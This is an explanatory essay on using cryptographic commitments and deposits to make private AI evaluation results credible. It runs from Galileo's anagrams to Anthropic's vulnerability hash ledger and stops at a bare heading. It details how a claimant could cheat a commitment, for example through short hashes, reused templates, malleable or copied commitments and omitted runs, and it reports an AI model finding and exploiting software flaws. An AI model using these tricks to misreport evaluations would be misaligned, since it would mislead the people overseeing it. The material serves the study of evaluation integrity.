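# Commitment Schemes and Deposits for Credible Disclosure of Private Evaluation Results

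## What problem do commitments and deposits address?

Commitment schemes and deposits, used together, suit a party (the claimant) that has learned something in private and wants others (the audience) to believe it, but cannot yet show what it has. A commitment scheme lets the claimant fix a message now without showing it, and later prove that the message has not changed. A deposit is money that the claimant locks up alongside the message and loses if it breaks a stated promise about the message. Commitment schemes come from cryptography, where parties who distrust each other use them. Deposits are much older, and builders, auction houses and courts all ask for them.

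Suppose an AI developer tests whether its system can break into computer networks without human help. The developer has said in advance that completing ten of the test's 100 tasks would make the system too dangerous to release, and the system completes four. Testing ends in March, but the developer cannot publish the report before September because it describes working attacks on software that other people still run. Customers, regulators and rival laboratories have to make decisions about the system in the meantime. The developer tells them that the system fell well short of that limit, and they have to decide how far to trust that statement without seeing the report.

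### Alteration, omission and truth

The audience has three separate doubts, and each calls for a different remedy.

One doubt is whether the developer backdated the report or someone altered it later. The developer might write the report in August, after seeing what competitors announced, and date it March. Or the March report might have recorded fourteen successes, which somebody later changed to four. A commitment removes this doubt. In March, the developer computes a short string of characters from the report and a secret random value, and publishes the string. In September, it publishes the report and the random value, a step called the opening. Anyone can then repeat the computation and compare the result with the March string. If the string has been on a public ledger since March, where everyone sees the same record and nobody can secretly change it, a match shows that this exact report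 existed in March.

Omission is harder to address. The developer might have run the test five times, with different instructions and tools, and committed to a separate report on each run. In September it opens the report with four successes and withholds the one with fourteen. Better cryptography would not help, because the opened report matches its string and the problem is what the audience never sees. It would help to set a rule, before testing starts, on which runs the developer must commit to and which commitments it must open, and to have some way of noticing a run that it left out.

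A commitment does not show that the report is true. The developer may have invented the figures, tested a weaker version of the system than the one it sells, or made an honest mistake in scoring. If it commits to a false report in March and opens it in September, every check on the string will still succeed. To find out whether the report is true, the audience needs evidence that somebody else can examine, such as complete logs of the test or a second run by an outsider. According to *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), anyone who uses an AI model on the strength of a published score would have to confirm that the developer ran this model on the test in question, that it reached the stated level, and that the model in service at a later date is still the same one.

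A commitment also gives the audience no evidence about the system's ability until it is opened. In March they receive only a string that looks random. If the string affects what they believe before September, it does so because the developer knows, when it makes its claim, that it will have to open the commitment in September or visibly fail to.

### Why a claimant cannot simply publish

The oldest reason to delay disclosure is that the details could be dangerous. According to the British Society for the History of Mathematics (BSHM), in *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, Roger Bacon used anagrams in the thirteenth century to hide discoveries he thought hazardous, including a recipe for gunpowder. The developer's report is also dangerous, since a reader could copy the attacks.

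An embargo is a promise to another party to delay publication. The developer may have told the makers of the vulnerable software that it will stay silent until they fix the flaws, and an outside evaluator may have signed a contract that lets the developer choose the publication date. Embargoes usually have an end date, so they are easy to combine with a commitment. The claimant can announce in March when it will open the commitment.

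Rivals give a claimant a commercial reason to keep a result secret. Robert Hooke, the English natural philosopher, described the difficulty in *A Description of Helioscopes, and Some Other Instruments* (1676). By his account, around 1660 he was negotiating with several wealthy backers over a watch accurate enough to find longitude at sea. They had no reason to think he was more than another pretender, so he showed them one part of the invention, a spring that regulated the balance of the watch, to "gain somewhat of belief". This persuaded them to offer terms worth several thousand pounds. The talks then collapsed over a clause that would have given the profits to anyone who improved on his principles once he had disclosed them, and Hooke kept the rest of the invention secret. When the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens later brought out a spring watch, Hooke had to fight for credit for the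 part he had disclosed, with only old papers and the memory of living witnesses to show that he had invented it earlier.

AI testing adds its own reason for secrecy. Test questions lose their value once the system being tested has been trained on them, because it may repeat memorized answers. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a finding that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Questions can also leak through use, because testing a commercial system over the internet means sending each question to the company that runs it, which may keep a copy. The attacks in the developer's report become harmless once the software makers fix the flaws, but the 100 tasks remain worth hiding for as long as anyone wants to test new systems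 with them. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing the test's design, which the developer could do in March. The design covers what the test measures and how its makers know that it measures it.

All of these reasons are legitimate, but a developer with something to hide can also use them as excuses. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is waiting for a software repair or for attention to move elsewhere. Setting a date for opening the commitment at the time it is made removes some of that ambiguity.

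### Cheap talk and verifiable evidence

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. The developer's announcement in March is cheap talk. The developer wants customers and would like regulators to leave it alone, and it can say "our system fell short of the danger level" just as easily when that is false.

A little arithmetic shows how much such a sentence can tell the audience. Let *p* be the probability that the audience gives, before hearing anything, to the system being below the danger level. Assume that a developer with a good result always announces it, and that a developer with a bad result makes the same announcement with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is below the danger level, given the announcement, is

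*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

If *p* = 0.7 and every developer with a bad result would lie, then *q* = 1 and the formula gives 0.7, the audience's initial estimate. It gives about 0.82 if half of them would lie, and about 0.96 if only one in ten would. The announcement is therefore informative only to the extent that developers with bad results would not make it, and the audience has little reason to expect that of a party with money at stake.

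A statement can be informative even when lying carries no penalty. If the speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker has no motive to mislead. An admission against interest is also more credible. If the developer had announced that its system completed fourteen tasks and that it was postponing the release, most people would have believed it. Even then, the developer might have had a motive to exaggerate, because a reputation for building powerful systems can attract investors.

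Published test scores for closed AI systems are largely cheap talk. South and colleagues write that outsiders must take such scores "at face value", because the developer keeps the model's internal parameters private and rerunning the test from outside is costly or impossible. A dishonest provider can make up the individual answers, or just the average. Having another company run the test does not necessarily solve the problem, because that company may also have a stake in the results. Truong and colleagues point to firms that both build private tests and score models on them, often while selling access or advice to the developers whose models they rank.

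Verifiable evidence, by contrast, is evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot forge, and that a third party can check. A developer with fourteen successes cannot produce authentic logs that show four, so if the audience requires authentic logs, *q* falls to zero for this kind of lie. The developer can still withhold evidence, so evidence alone does not remove the doubt about omission.

A deposit lowers *q* in another way, by making the developer lose money if it is caught lying. In March, the developer places a sum with a neutral holder under written terms. It loses the money if it fails to open its commitment by 30 September, or if an agreed examiner finds that the report misstates the test. Taking all or part of the deposit after a breach is called slashing. The first condition is much easier to apply, because anyone can see on 1 October whether the commitment is still closed, whereas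 finding the report false requires access to evidence and someone with the standing to judge it. How far a deposit changes behaviour depends on its size and the chance of detection, so even a large deposit won't deter a developer from lying if it expects nobody to examine the logs.

### Sealed claims before cryptography

People were making commitments centuries before a mathematical theory of them existed, mainly to settle who had discovered something first. Biagioli (2012), in *From ciphers to confidentiality*, argues that much of the apparent secretiveness of scientists was a defence against the risks of claiming priority. Scientists had to show a discovery to an editor, a referee or a clerk to register it, and any of these people might steal or leak it.

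Galileo dealt with this problem by using anagrams. On 25 July 1610 he saw through his telescope what looked like a small companion on each side of Saturn. He wanted the credit but was not ready to announce the discovery, so he sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler and others a jumble of letters, as MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars* recounts. Unscrambled, the 37 letters read *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". The jumble served as a commitment, which Galileo could open by revealing the Latin sentence.

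Galileo's anagram was a weak commitment because its letters could be rearranged into more than one meaningful sentence. Kepler rearranged them into a greeting to twin offspring of Mars and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons, according to Bananagrammer (2009), a blog about word games. Kepler's Latin was poor, but his sentence used exactly the same 37 letters. Had an astronomer found two moons of Mars that autumn, Galileo could have claimed them with the anagram he had already sent. In 1668 the mathematician John Wallis called for an international standard to prevent people from reading unintended meanings into a cipher, and Huygens had already proposed rules that included a limit of sixty letters, according to BSHM. Galileo's intended sentence was also wrong, because the companions of Saturn it described were the planet's rings, blurred by a weak telescope.

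Hooke filled the last page of his 1676 book with a list of ten inventions that he intended to publish. Five are marked only "Discovered", which is cheap talk. Four are followed by anagrams, including *ceiiinosssttuu* for "the true Theory of Elasticity or Springiness". In 1678, in a passage quoted by physics.info, Hooke revealed that these letters stood for *ut tensio sic vis*, meaning that the force of a spring is proportional to its stretch. This is now called Hooke's law. BSHM notes that he explained only two of the four anagrams and never published the solution to the one on the best shape for an arch. His contemporaries could not tell whether the unexplained anagrams hid good ideas, mistakes or nothing. According to cs4fn, a computer science magazine, an astronomer who used an anagram revealed the solution if he turned out to be right and forgot about the puzzle if he turned out to be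 wrong.

An anagram in a private letter also needs a witness to its date. In October 1690 Huygens sent the German mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz a cipher containing his solution to a problem about the curve of a hanging chain, and asked for Leibniz's solution in the same form. He thought they should exchange ciphers before solutions, since whoever saw the other's solution first could falsely claim to have found it already. Leibniz never sent a cipher. In March 1691 Huygens left a copy of his own revised cipher with a friend, who could also vouch for it.

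The French Academy of Sciences formalized the role of witness by letting authors leave sealed, signed notes with its secretary and later take them back or have them opened. Pour la Science (2013) dates the first of these notes to 1735, though it also describes older packets, including one from 1701 by the mathematician Johann Bernoulli. Bernoulli set the condition for opening in advance, asking the Academy to wait until his brother Jacob had published on the same problem, but his solution was incorrect. Depositors had left more than 16,000 notes by 1983, and only a small fraction of all the notes were ever opened or returned at the depositor's request.

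The system worked for some depositors. In 1857, while his research was still incomplete, Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville deposited two sealed notes describing a machine for recording the voice. In 1860 he realised that others were working in the field and asked the Académie des sciences to open the notes, and he is credited with the invention today, as The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission* reports. The Academy itself promises very little. Under its *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), a deposit gives a definite date to the discoveries that a note is "supposed" to contain.

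The N-ray affair shows why that wording is prudent. In 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist at Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which observers detected as a faint brightening of a screen in the dark. He published fourteen papers on it in the Academy's journal over two years. For four of them, he had deposited a sealed note with a very similar title weeks or months earlier. Other physicists also deposited sealed notes. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed to work, but Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. According to Pour la Science, Wood's account in *Nature* in September 1904 ended the enthusiasm. The Academy's sealed notes were authentic and reliably dated, but they concerned a phenomenon that did not exist. Neither Blondlot nor his colleagues ever asked the Academy to open their notes,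 and they lost no money by leaving them sealed because they had staked none.

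## What does a published commitment prove?

An opened commitment proves that the report existed in March only if the developer computed the string properly and somebody else recorded the date.

### Building a hash commitment

The usual tool for making a commitment is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA3-256, a United States government standard, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to find two files that share a string.

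The developer's commitment takes six steps:

1. Message. The developer saves the finished report as a file, *m*.
2. Nonce. A computer generates a secret random value of 256 bits, *r*.
3. Hash. The developer joins the two and computes *c* = H(*m*, *r*), where H is the hash function.
4. Publication. The developer puts *c* on a public ledger in March and keeps *m* and *r* to itself.
5. Opening. In September it publishes *m* and *r*.
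6. Check. Anyone can compute H(*m*, *r*) and compare the result with *c*.

If the developer loses the nonce, or re-saves the report in a newer file format, it can no longer open the commitment, and the audience cannot tell this accident from a refusal. The parties also have to fix the length of the nonce in advance, or the developer could shift the boundary between message and nonce. For example, the message "4" followed by a nonce that starts with 1 gives the same joined text as the message "41" followed by the rest of that nonce, so the developer could open the same commitment as either four successes or forty-one. *A Sealed-bid Auction with Fund Binding* (2022), which uses this construction to seal bids, avoids the problem by fixing the whole input at 768 bits.

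### Why the nonce matters

Suppose the developer commits only to its score, as a percentage with one decimal place, and leaves out the nonce. The score has only 1,001 possible values, from 0.0 to 100.0, so anyone can hash them all on a laptop in a fraction of a second and see which hash matches the published string. Committing to the full report without a nonce is safer, but if the developer writes every report from the same template, a reader of last year's report could fill in the blanks with each possible score and hash the results.

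With a nonce, the reader has to guess the random value as well as the score, and a 256-bit nonce has 2^256 possible values. Rotem (2023) shows in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* that if the nonce has λ bits and the reader computes *q* hashes, the reader's chance of telling two candidate messages apart exceeds one half by at most *q* / (2^λ − *q*). For a 256-bit nonce and 2^80 hashes, that is about one in 2^176.

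The calculation assumes that the hash function behaves like a function chosen at random, an idealization called the random oracle model. Real hash functions are fixed programs, and Rotem describes applying the model's results to them as a heuristic with no formal justification. Researchers have built artificial schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function. According to Rotem, nobody has yet found this weakness in a scheme designed for actual use.

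### Hiding and binding

Cryptographers define both properties as games against an adversary. The adversary must be efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by every fixed power of λ as λ grows.

In the hiding game, the adversary chooses two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁. The committer picks one by tossing a fair coin, commits to it, and gives the adversary the resulting string. The adversary then guesses which message was chosen. A scheme is hiding if every efficient adversary guesses correctly with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount. The score commitment without a nonce fails this definition because an adversary can choose 4.0 and 14.0, hash both, and compare the results with the string to guess correctly every time.

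In the binding game, the adversary plays the dishonest claimant. It wins if it produces one string *c* and two openings, (*m*₀, *r*₀) and (*m*₁, *r*₁), where *m*₀ ≠ *m*₁ and both openings pass the check. A scheme is binding if every efficient adversary wins with at most negligible probability.

The adversary can choose the string and both messages, which makes its task easier. Before March, the developer could write one report with four successes and another with fourteen, then hash each with many different nonces until a string from one report matched a string from the other. Because each new string can match any string already produced from the other report, a match takes around 2^(*n*/2) attempts for a hash of *n* bits, far fewer than 2^*n*. For 256 bits that is 2^128 attempts, which no computer could complete. But if the developer published only the first 16 of the 64 characters to save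 space, about 4.3 billion attempts would be enough, and an ordinary computer can make those within hours, so the audience should insist on the full string.

### The Pedersen scheme

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, uses algebra in place of a hash function. His scheme needs a group, which here means a finite set of numbers with a form of multiplication that never leads outside the set. The group has a prime number *p* of elements, and two of them, *g* and *h*, are public. To commit to a number *m* between 0 and *p* − 1, the claimant draws *r* at random from the same range and publishes

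Commit(*m*, *r*) = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*.

The claimant must not know the discrete logarithm of *h*, the number *x* for which *g*^*x* = *h*. To commit to a report, the claimant can convert the report's hash into a number in this range and commit to that number.

A group small enough to work by hand shows both properties. It consists of the powers of 2, with multiplication done in the ordinary way except that only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. These powers take eleven values, so *p* = 11, and *g* = 2 and *h* = 3 both belong to the group. To commit to four successes with *r* = 2, the developer computes 2^4 × 3^2 = 144 and publishes the remainder, 6. Ten successes, the danger level, would also have given 6 with *r* = 4, since 2^10 × 3^4 = 82,944 leaves the same remainder. Each count from 0 to 10 has exactly one value of *r* that gives 6, and every value of *r* was equally likely, so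 the audience can learn nothing about the count from the published 6, however long they compute. Cryptographers call this perfect hiding.

The same example shows how the developer could cheat. If it knows that both (4, 2) and (10, 4) lead to 6, it can open the commitment either way. But anyone with two openings, (*m*, *r*) and (*m*′, *r*′), can also compute the discrete logarithm of *h*:

*x* = (*m* − *m*′) / (*r*′ − *r*), calculated modulo *p*.

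Here that gives −6 / 2 = −3, which is 8 modulo 11, and 2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3. Cheating is therefore at least as hard as finding a discrete logarithm. This takes a few seconds in the small group, but nobody knows a feasible method on existing computers for a suitable group with around 2^256 elements. Binding in Pedersen's scheme is computational, meaning it holds only against claimants with limited computing power. *Automated Cryptographic Analysis of the Pedersen Commitment Scheme* (2017) confirms the proofs of both properties with proof-checking software.

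All of this fails if the developer chooses *h*, because it could pick *x* first, compute *h* = *g*^*x*, and then open its commitments to any number it liked. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre choose *g* and *h*, or that the participants generate them together by a coin-flipping procedure.

No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If hiding is perfect, every message could have produced the published string, so a claimant with unlimited computing power could find an opening for any message by trying every nonce. If binding is perfect, only one message fits the string, and an audience with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every message with every nonce. A designer has to decide which side gets the unconditional guarantee. Pedersen's scheme gives it to the claimant, whose unopened findings stay secret however powerful computers become. The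 audience is protected as long as the claimant can't compute the discrete logarithm before the opening. With a 256-bit hash commitment, both sides rely on limits to computing power.

### Copied and altered commitments

The definitions of hiding and binding leave a gap that matters when several parties commit at once. A rival laboratory can take the developer's Pedersen commitment and multiply it by *g*²:

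*g*² × *g*^*m* × *h*^*r* = *g*^(*m*+2) × *h*^*r*.

The result is a valid commitment to *m* + 2, and the rival made it without knowing *m* or *r*. In September the developer publishes *m* = 4 and *r* = 2, and the rival immediately opens its own commitment with 6 and the same *r*. Cryptographers call a scheme that allows this malleable. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) considers sealed-bid auctions, where a bidder could use this to beat a competitor's secret bid by exactly two.

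In testing, outright copying could do more damage. Suppose two outside evaluators each test a developer's system and commit to their scores before either opens, so that neither can adjust its result to fit the other's. A lazy evaluator could skip the test and publish the other's commitment as its own. Once the honest evaluator opened its commitment, the lazy one would open with the same message and nonce, and the audience would believe that two independent tests had agreed. A good hash function prevents a rival from adding two to a hidden score, but it doesn't prevent this copying.

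Putting the claimant's name inside the message solves most of the copying problem, because a copied string then opens to a report that names the original claimant. For Pedersen commitments, Ferreira and Weinberg recommend adding a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. The audience can also reject any string that has already appeared.

### Opening one part at a time

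A single commitment to the report forces the developer to publish everything or nothing. A Merkle tree lets it commit to many items with one string and open each item separately. Suppose the report has four parts: the test's design, the score, the logs and the working attacks. The developer draws a nonce for each part and computes four hashes, called leaves, which it then combines in pairs:

- L₁ = H(design, *r*₁), L₂ = H(score, *r*₂), L₃ = H(logs, *r*₃), L₄ = H(attacks, *r*₄)
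- A = H(L₁, L₂) and B = H(L₃, L₄)
- root = H(A, B)

The developer first publishes only the root. To open the score, it publishes the score, *r*₂, L₁ and B. A reader hashes the score with its nonce to get L₂, combines that with L₁ to get A, combines A with B, and compares the result with the root. The reader learns the score and nothing about the other three parts. Every part needs its own nonce because opening the score makes L₁ public, and without a nonce readers could test guesses about the design against L₁. The number of extra hashes grows slowly, from two for four items to twenty for a million. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) notes that a claimant cannot open the same position in the tree to two different items unless it can find two inputs with the same hash.

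The most detailed plan for using such a tree comes from arms control. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed commitments for declaring NATO and Soviet conventional forces as early as 1990, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, apply the idea to North Korea. The United States wants a complete declaration of the country's nuclear and missile sites early in any disarmament talks. North Korea has good reason to refuse, because the declaration would be a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole declaration at the start and open it site by site as the talks advanced.

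Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over the map of North Korea and give each point its own leaf. Perhaps 100 to 200 leaves would contain a commitment to a site, and each of the rest would contain a commitment to the statement that no site exists there. North Korean diplomats would hand over only the root, a string of 256 or 512 bits. Because each location has one fixed leaf, North Korea could later prove whether it had declared a site at given coordinates without disclosing anything about other locations.

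A site's leaf has two layers. The outer layer holds the site's type, coordinates and status, along with a hash of the inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material stored there. North Korea could open the outer layer when it disclosed the site and the inner layer shortly before an inspection. Opening the inner layer only shows what North Korea declared at the start, so inspectors would then count what was there. North Korea would also agree not to move weapons between sites, and satellites could monitor for movements.

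Inspections are also needed to test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would open the leaf. If the leaf showed a declared site, the site would wait for a later inspection. If the leaf was empty, it would trigger a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the beginning. The argument works for sites that the United States has a fair chance of finding by other means. It is much weaker for a tunnel that no satellite has noticed, because nobody would ask about those coordinates, and a false statement that nothing is there would pass every cryptographic check.

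A treaty declaration might stay sealed for years, and hash functions become easier to attack over time. After years of warnings, researchers produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. This kind of attack helps a claimant that has not yet committed and can prepare both documents in advance. Altering an existing declaration is much harder, because the claimant would have to find a new text that matches the hash already published. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that the commitment stays binding as long as one of them resists collisions, and making new commitments if doubts arise.

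AI systems may speed up this ageing. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tested five AI models on attacking 191 cryptographic designs, including 50 hash functions that lost the competition to become the SHA-3 standard. Each model broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 designs with known practical attacks. Each also broke, at full strength, between 6 and 12 of the other 142, for which the researchers had found no published practical attack. The set did not include the competition's winner, so these results are no reason to distrust a six-month commitment made with SHA3-256, but they strengthen the case for combining hash functions in a declaration that has to last for decades.

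### Hashed benchmark answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashes for a different purpose, to let AI developers test whether their models can supply dangerous facts, for example about biological weapons, without anyone publishing those facts in an answer key. Experts write questions with short answers and hash the answers. An auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer independently and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor, who never sees a readable answer, publishes only the questions that enough experts answered and for which the hashes match, along with the hashed answers. A developer can then put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches.

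These answers are hashed without a secret nonce, because developers could not check their models' answers if doing so required a value that only the experts knew. Bricman includes the text of the question in each hash, so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashed answers and use it on every question. But the question is public, so an attacker can still guess answers one at a time, and a yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses.

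Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, set to take about a minute per guess on one processor core. A million guesses would take one core almost two years, or a thousand cores about 17 hours. Slowness cannot protect an answer with few possible values, because a single core could try all 1,001 possible scores from the earlier example in about 17 hours.

An attacker can save time by letting a language model rank the guesses. If the model gives the right answer in its first hundred attempts, the attacker needs at most 100 minutes to find out which one it is. Bricman replies that such a model already had the knowledge to some extent, but concedes that confirming the right answer would be valuable to a malicious user. The concession seems stronger than the reply, since the attacker had a hundred candidates and no way to choose between them. The method works best for obscure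 answers with only one possible spelling, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a correct answer with one character out of place counts as wrong.

A hashmark does nothing to stop a developer from misreporting its score. A developer whose model answered every question could claim that the model had failed most of them, and Bricman accepts that the method is useful only to developers who sincerely want to know the result.

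### Where the date comes from

A hash contains no date. If the developer posts the hash on its own website, it also controls the date shown there, and in August it could add a hash labelled "March". The date has to come from a record that the developer cannot change. The developer could print the hash in a newspaper, or send it to several regulators and competitors, as Huygens left his cipher with a friend.

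A blockchain is a public ledger that spreads this job over many computers. Wong and colleagues describe the ledger as a series of blocks, each containing a batch of entries, a timestamp and the hash of the previous block. To insert a string into a block from March, the developer would have to change that block's hash, and therefore every later block, in copies that other people hold.

The ledger gives the latest date the developer could have made the commitment, but sometimes the audience also needs the earliest. In the treaty proposal, the inspectors supply a random number that North Korea has to include in each site's commitment. Since North Korea could not have known the number beforehand, it must have made the commitment after receiving it. An evaluator could likewise give the developer a random number on 1 March. This would show that the developer made the commitment on or after that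 date, but the developer could still have copied an old report into it.

### What the audience still has to find out

An opened commitment shows that the revealed text existed by the recorded date, but readers still need logs or a second test to judge whether the text is true.

A published commitment also doesn't prove who wrote the report. A contractor who saw the report in February could have put its own name on a copy and committed to it before the developer did. A digital signature identifies the key used to sign a commitment, but the key's holder may not have run the test.

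An evaluator could partly address the problem of omitted runs by borrowing from the treaty grid, which assigns a leaf to every location, including the empty ones. If the evaluator assigned a leaf to every planned run before testing started, a missing result would leave a visible gap.

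## How have commit-then-reveal disclosures worked in practice?

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published encrypted answers to ten research questions and released the answers eight days later. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began publishing hashes of software flaws it could not yet disclose. Neither group put up a deposit, so each risked only its reputation.

### Anthropic's sealed vulnerabilities

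On 7 April Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. It said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws but described only a few, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. They conceded that withholding the rest made some of their claims "difficult to verify". To hold themselves to account, they published SHA-3 hashes of flaws and attack programs they already had.

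One of these hashes commits Anthropic to a document about a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that separates a cloud provider's customers when they share a computer. Carlini and colleagues did not name the product, but they stated that a user of one virtual machine could write into the host computer's memory, and that Mythos Preview had failed to turn this into a working attack. The hash has 56 characters, or 224 bits, which is long enough that Anthropic cannot in practice find two different documents that match it.

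Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the affected party. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. But outsiders did not know when, or whether, Anthropic had reported a given flaw, so they could not tell when a hash was overdue. A fixed calendar date would have avoided this, but at the risk of exposing a flaw before anyone had repaired it.

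Anthropic has since built a public ledger with one SHA-3-512 hash for each finding, and it reveals each entry in stages (Anthropic, 2026). Before it notifies the software's maintainers, readers see only the hash and a commitment date. Once it has sent its report, it adds a status, the discovery date and severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the class of bug and gives the finding's identifier. Unlike a severity rating, the project's name would greatly narrow an attacker's search for the flaw.

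In the edition of 2 November 2026, Anthropic gives these totals:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had checked 1,862 of the findings before Anthropic reported them to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws.

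### What the ledger proves

The dates in the ledger are weak evidence of when each hash was computed. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. A reader who finds an entry dated 3 May therefore cannot tell from the ledger alone whether the hash existed in May.

Outsiders can date entries more reliably by saving copies of the ledger. A hash that appears in a copy saved in June must have existed by June, whatever date Anthropic gives it. Each edition also carries a checksum, a single hash of all the data behind the page. Readers can use it to confirm that the figures match the underlying data, but because it sits on Anthropic's own website, it doesn't prove when the data existed. If Anthropic posted each new checksum to a public ledger that it did not run, the checksum would show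 that every entry in the edition existed by the posting date, much as the root of a Merkle tree would.

Anthropic can withdraw an entry at any stage, but its rule is that the hash and commitment date stay in the table, marked as withdrawn. Quietly deleting a finding that turned out to be wrong would break this rule, and anyone with an older copy of the table could detect it. The rule does not require Anthropic to reveal what it withdraws, so readers can count the withdrawn entries but may never learn what was in them.

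A more serious limit is that the ledger includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which leaves 30,617 of the 37,966 candidates without an entry. Some of those may be false alarms or duplicates, and others may be awaiting review. Readers can't work out from the ledger how often the models were wrong, because Anthropic had no reason to enter their mistakes.

Anthropic also has no deadline for reporting the remaining entries. The ledger has 2,262 more entries than there are reported findings. Some of these may be withdrawn, and the rest are waiting for a report. The disclosure window starts only when Anthropic sends the report, so an unreported finding could stay sealed forever without the company breaking any promise. Anthropic gives an innocent explanation for the backlog, saying that human checking is the slowest step.

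### What critics asked for and what they got

Critics wanted evidence they could examine in April. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports had agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but that figure did not measure the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Researchers testing similar models had found that a system able to detect nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that was already correct.

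flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post from six days after the launch, lists what its author expected from a security report and did not find in the system card, the 244-page document that Anthropic published with the model. The missing items include entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, confirmation by the software's makers, a false-alarm rate and a replication by outsiders. "Artifact hashes" are on the list too. Anthropic had in fact published hashes, though in the separate article by Carlini and colleagues, and they could not have supplied any of the other items. The string for the virtual machine flaw would have looked just as random if the document behind it had been blank. (A zero-knowledge proof, which Google has used for a finding about quantum circuits, can give outsiders something to check at once.)

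The same post shows how much more a critic can do with a published result. Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview produced working attacks on part of the Firefox browser in 181 of 250 runs (72.4%). flyingpenguin pointed out that, according to Anthropic's own system card, the success rate fell to 4.4% without the two most exploitable bugs, which gives a very different impression of the model. If Anthropic had committed to only the first figure, the commitment would still have verified when opened.

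By November Anthropic's page listed about 95 public CVE records, along with GitHub advisories. Together they cover roughly a hundred findings in projects that include Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL. Maintainers decide whether to issue an advisory, so these records are better evidence than Anthropic's word. They address the complaint about missing CVE entries and partly meet the demand for confirmation by the software's makers, but they cover little more than 1% of the ledger.

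These records are not openings in the strict sense, because the main ledger page gives only a title and an internal number for each public flaw, without the exact text that Anthropic hashed. A CVE record is good evidence that the flaw was real, but readers need the exact text to verify that Anthropic had already described it when it published the hash.

The evidence on false alarms has grown from 198 reviewed reports to 6,376, and the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the larger set. This is a strong result, but Anthropic engaged the firms and prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws for review, so the rate may not hold for the tens of thousands of candidates that nobody outside the company has reviewed. The confirmed findings also include bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

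Across 1,868 findings, the firms' severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 88.0% of cases, close to April's 89%. But of the 302 findings Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%. They also raised some other findings to critical, bringing their total to 189. Anthropic says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they know how each project judges severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues projected more than a thousand further critical flaws if the early agreement held for the remaining findings. That projection depends on the critical ratings, for which agreement has been lower.

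A correctly opened commitment would show that Anthropic knew of a flaw by a certain date, but not which model found it or how much a person helped. According to flyingpenguin, the security start-up AISLE tested eight small, freely available models on the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight detected it. Pointing a model at a known flaw is much easier than searching an operating system for an unknown one, so the test does not refute Anthropic's claim. It does show that a correctly opened commitment to a real bug is poor evidence that only one model could have found it.

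### First Proof

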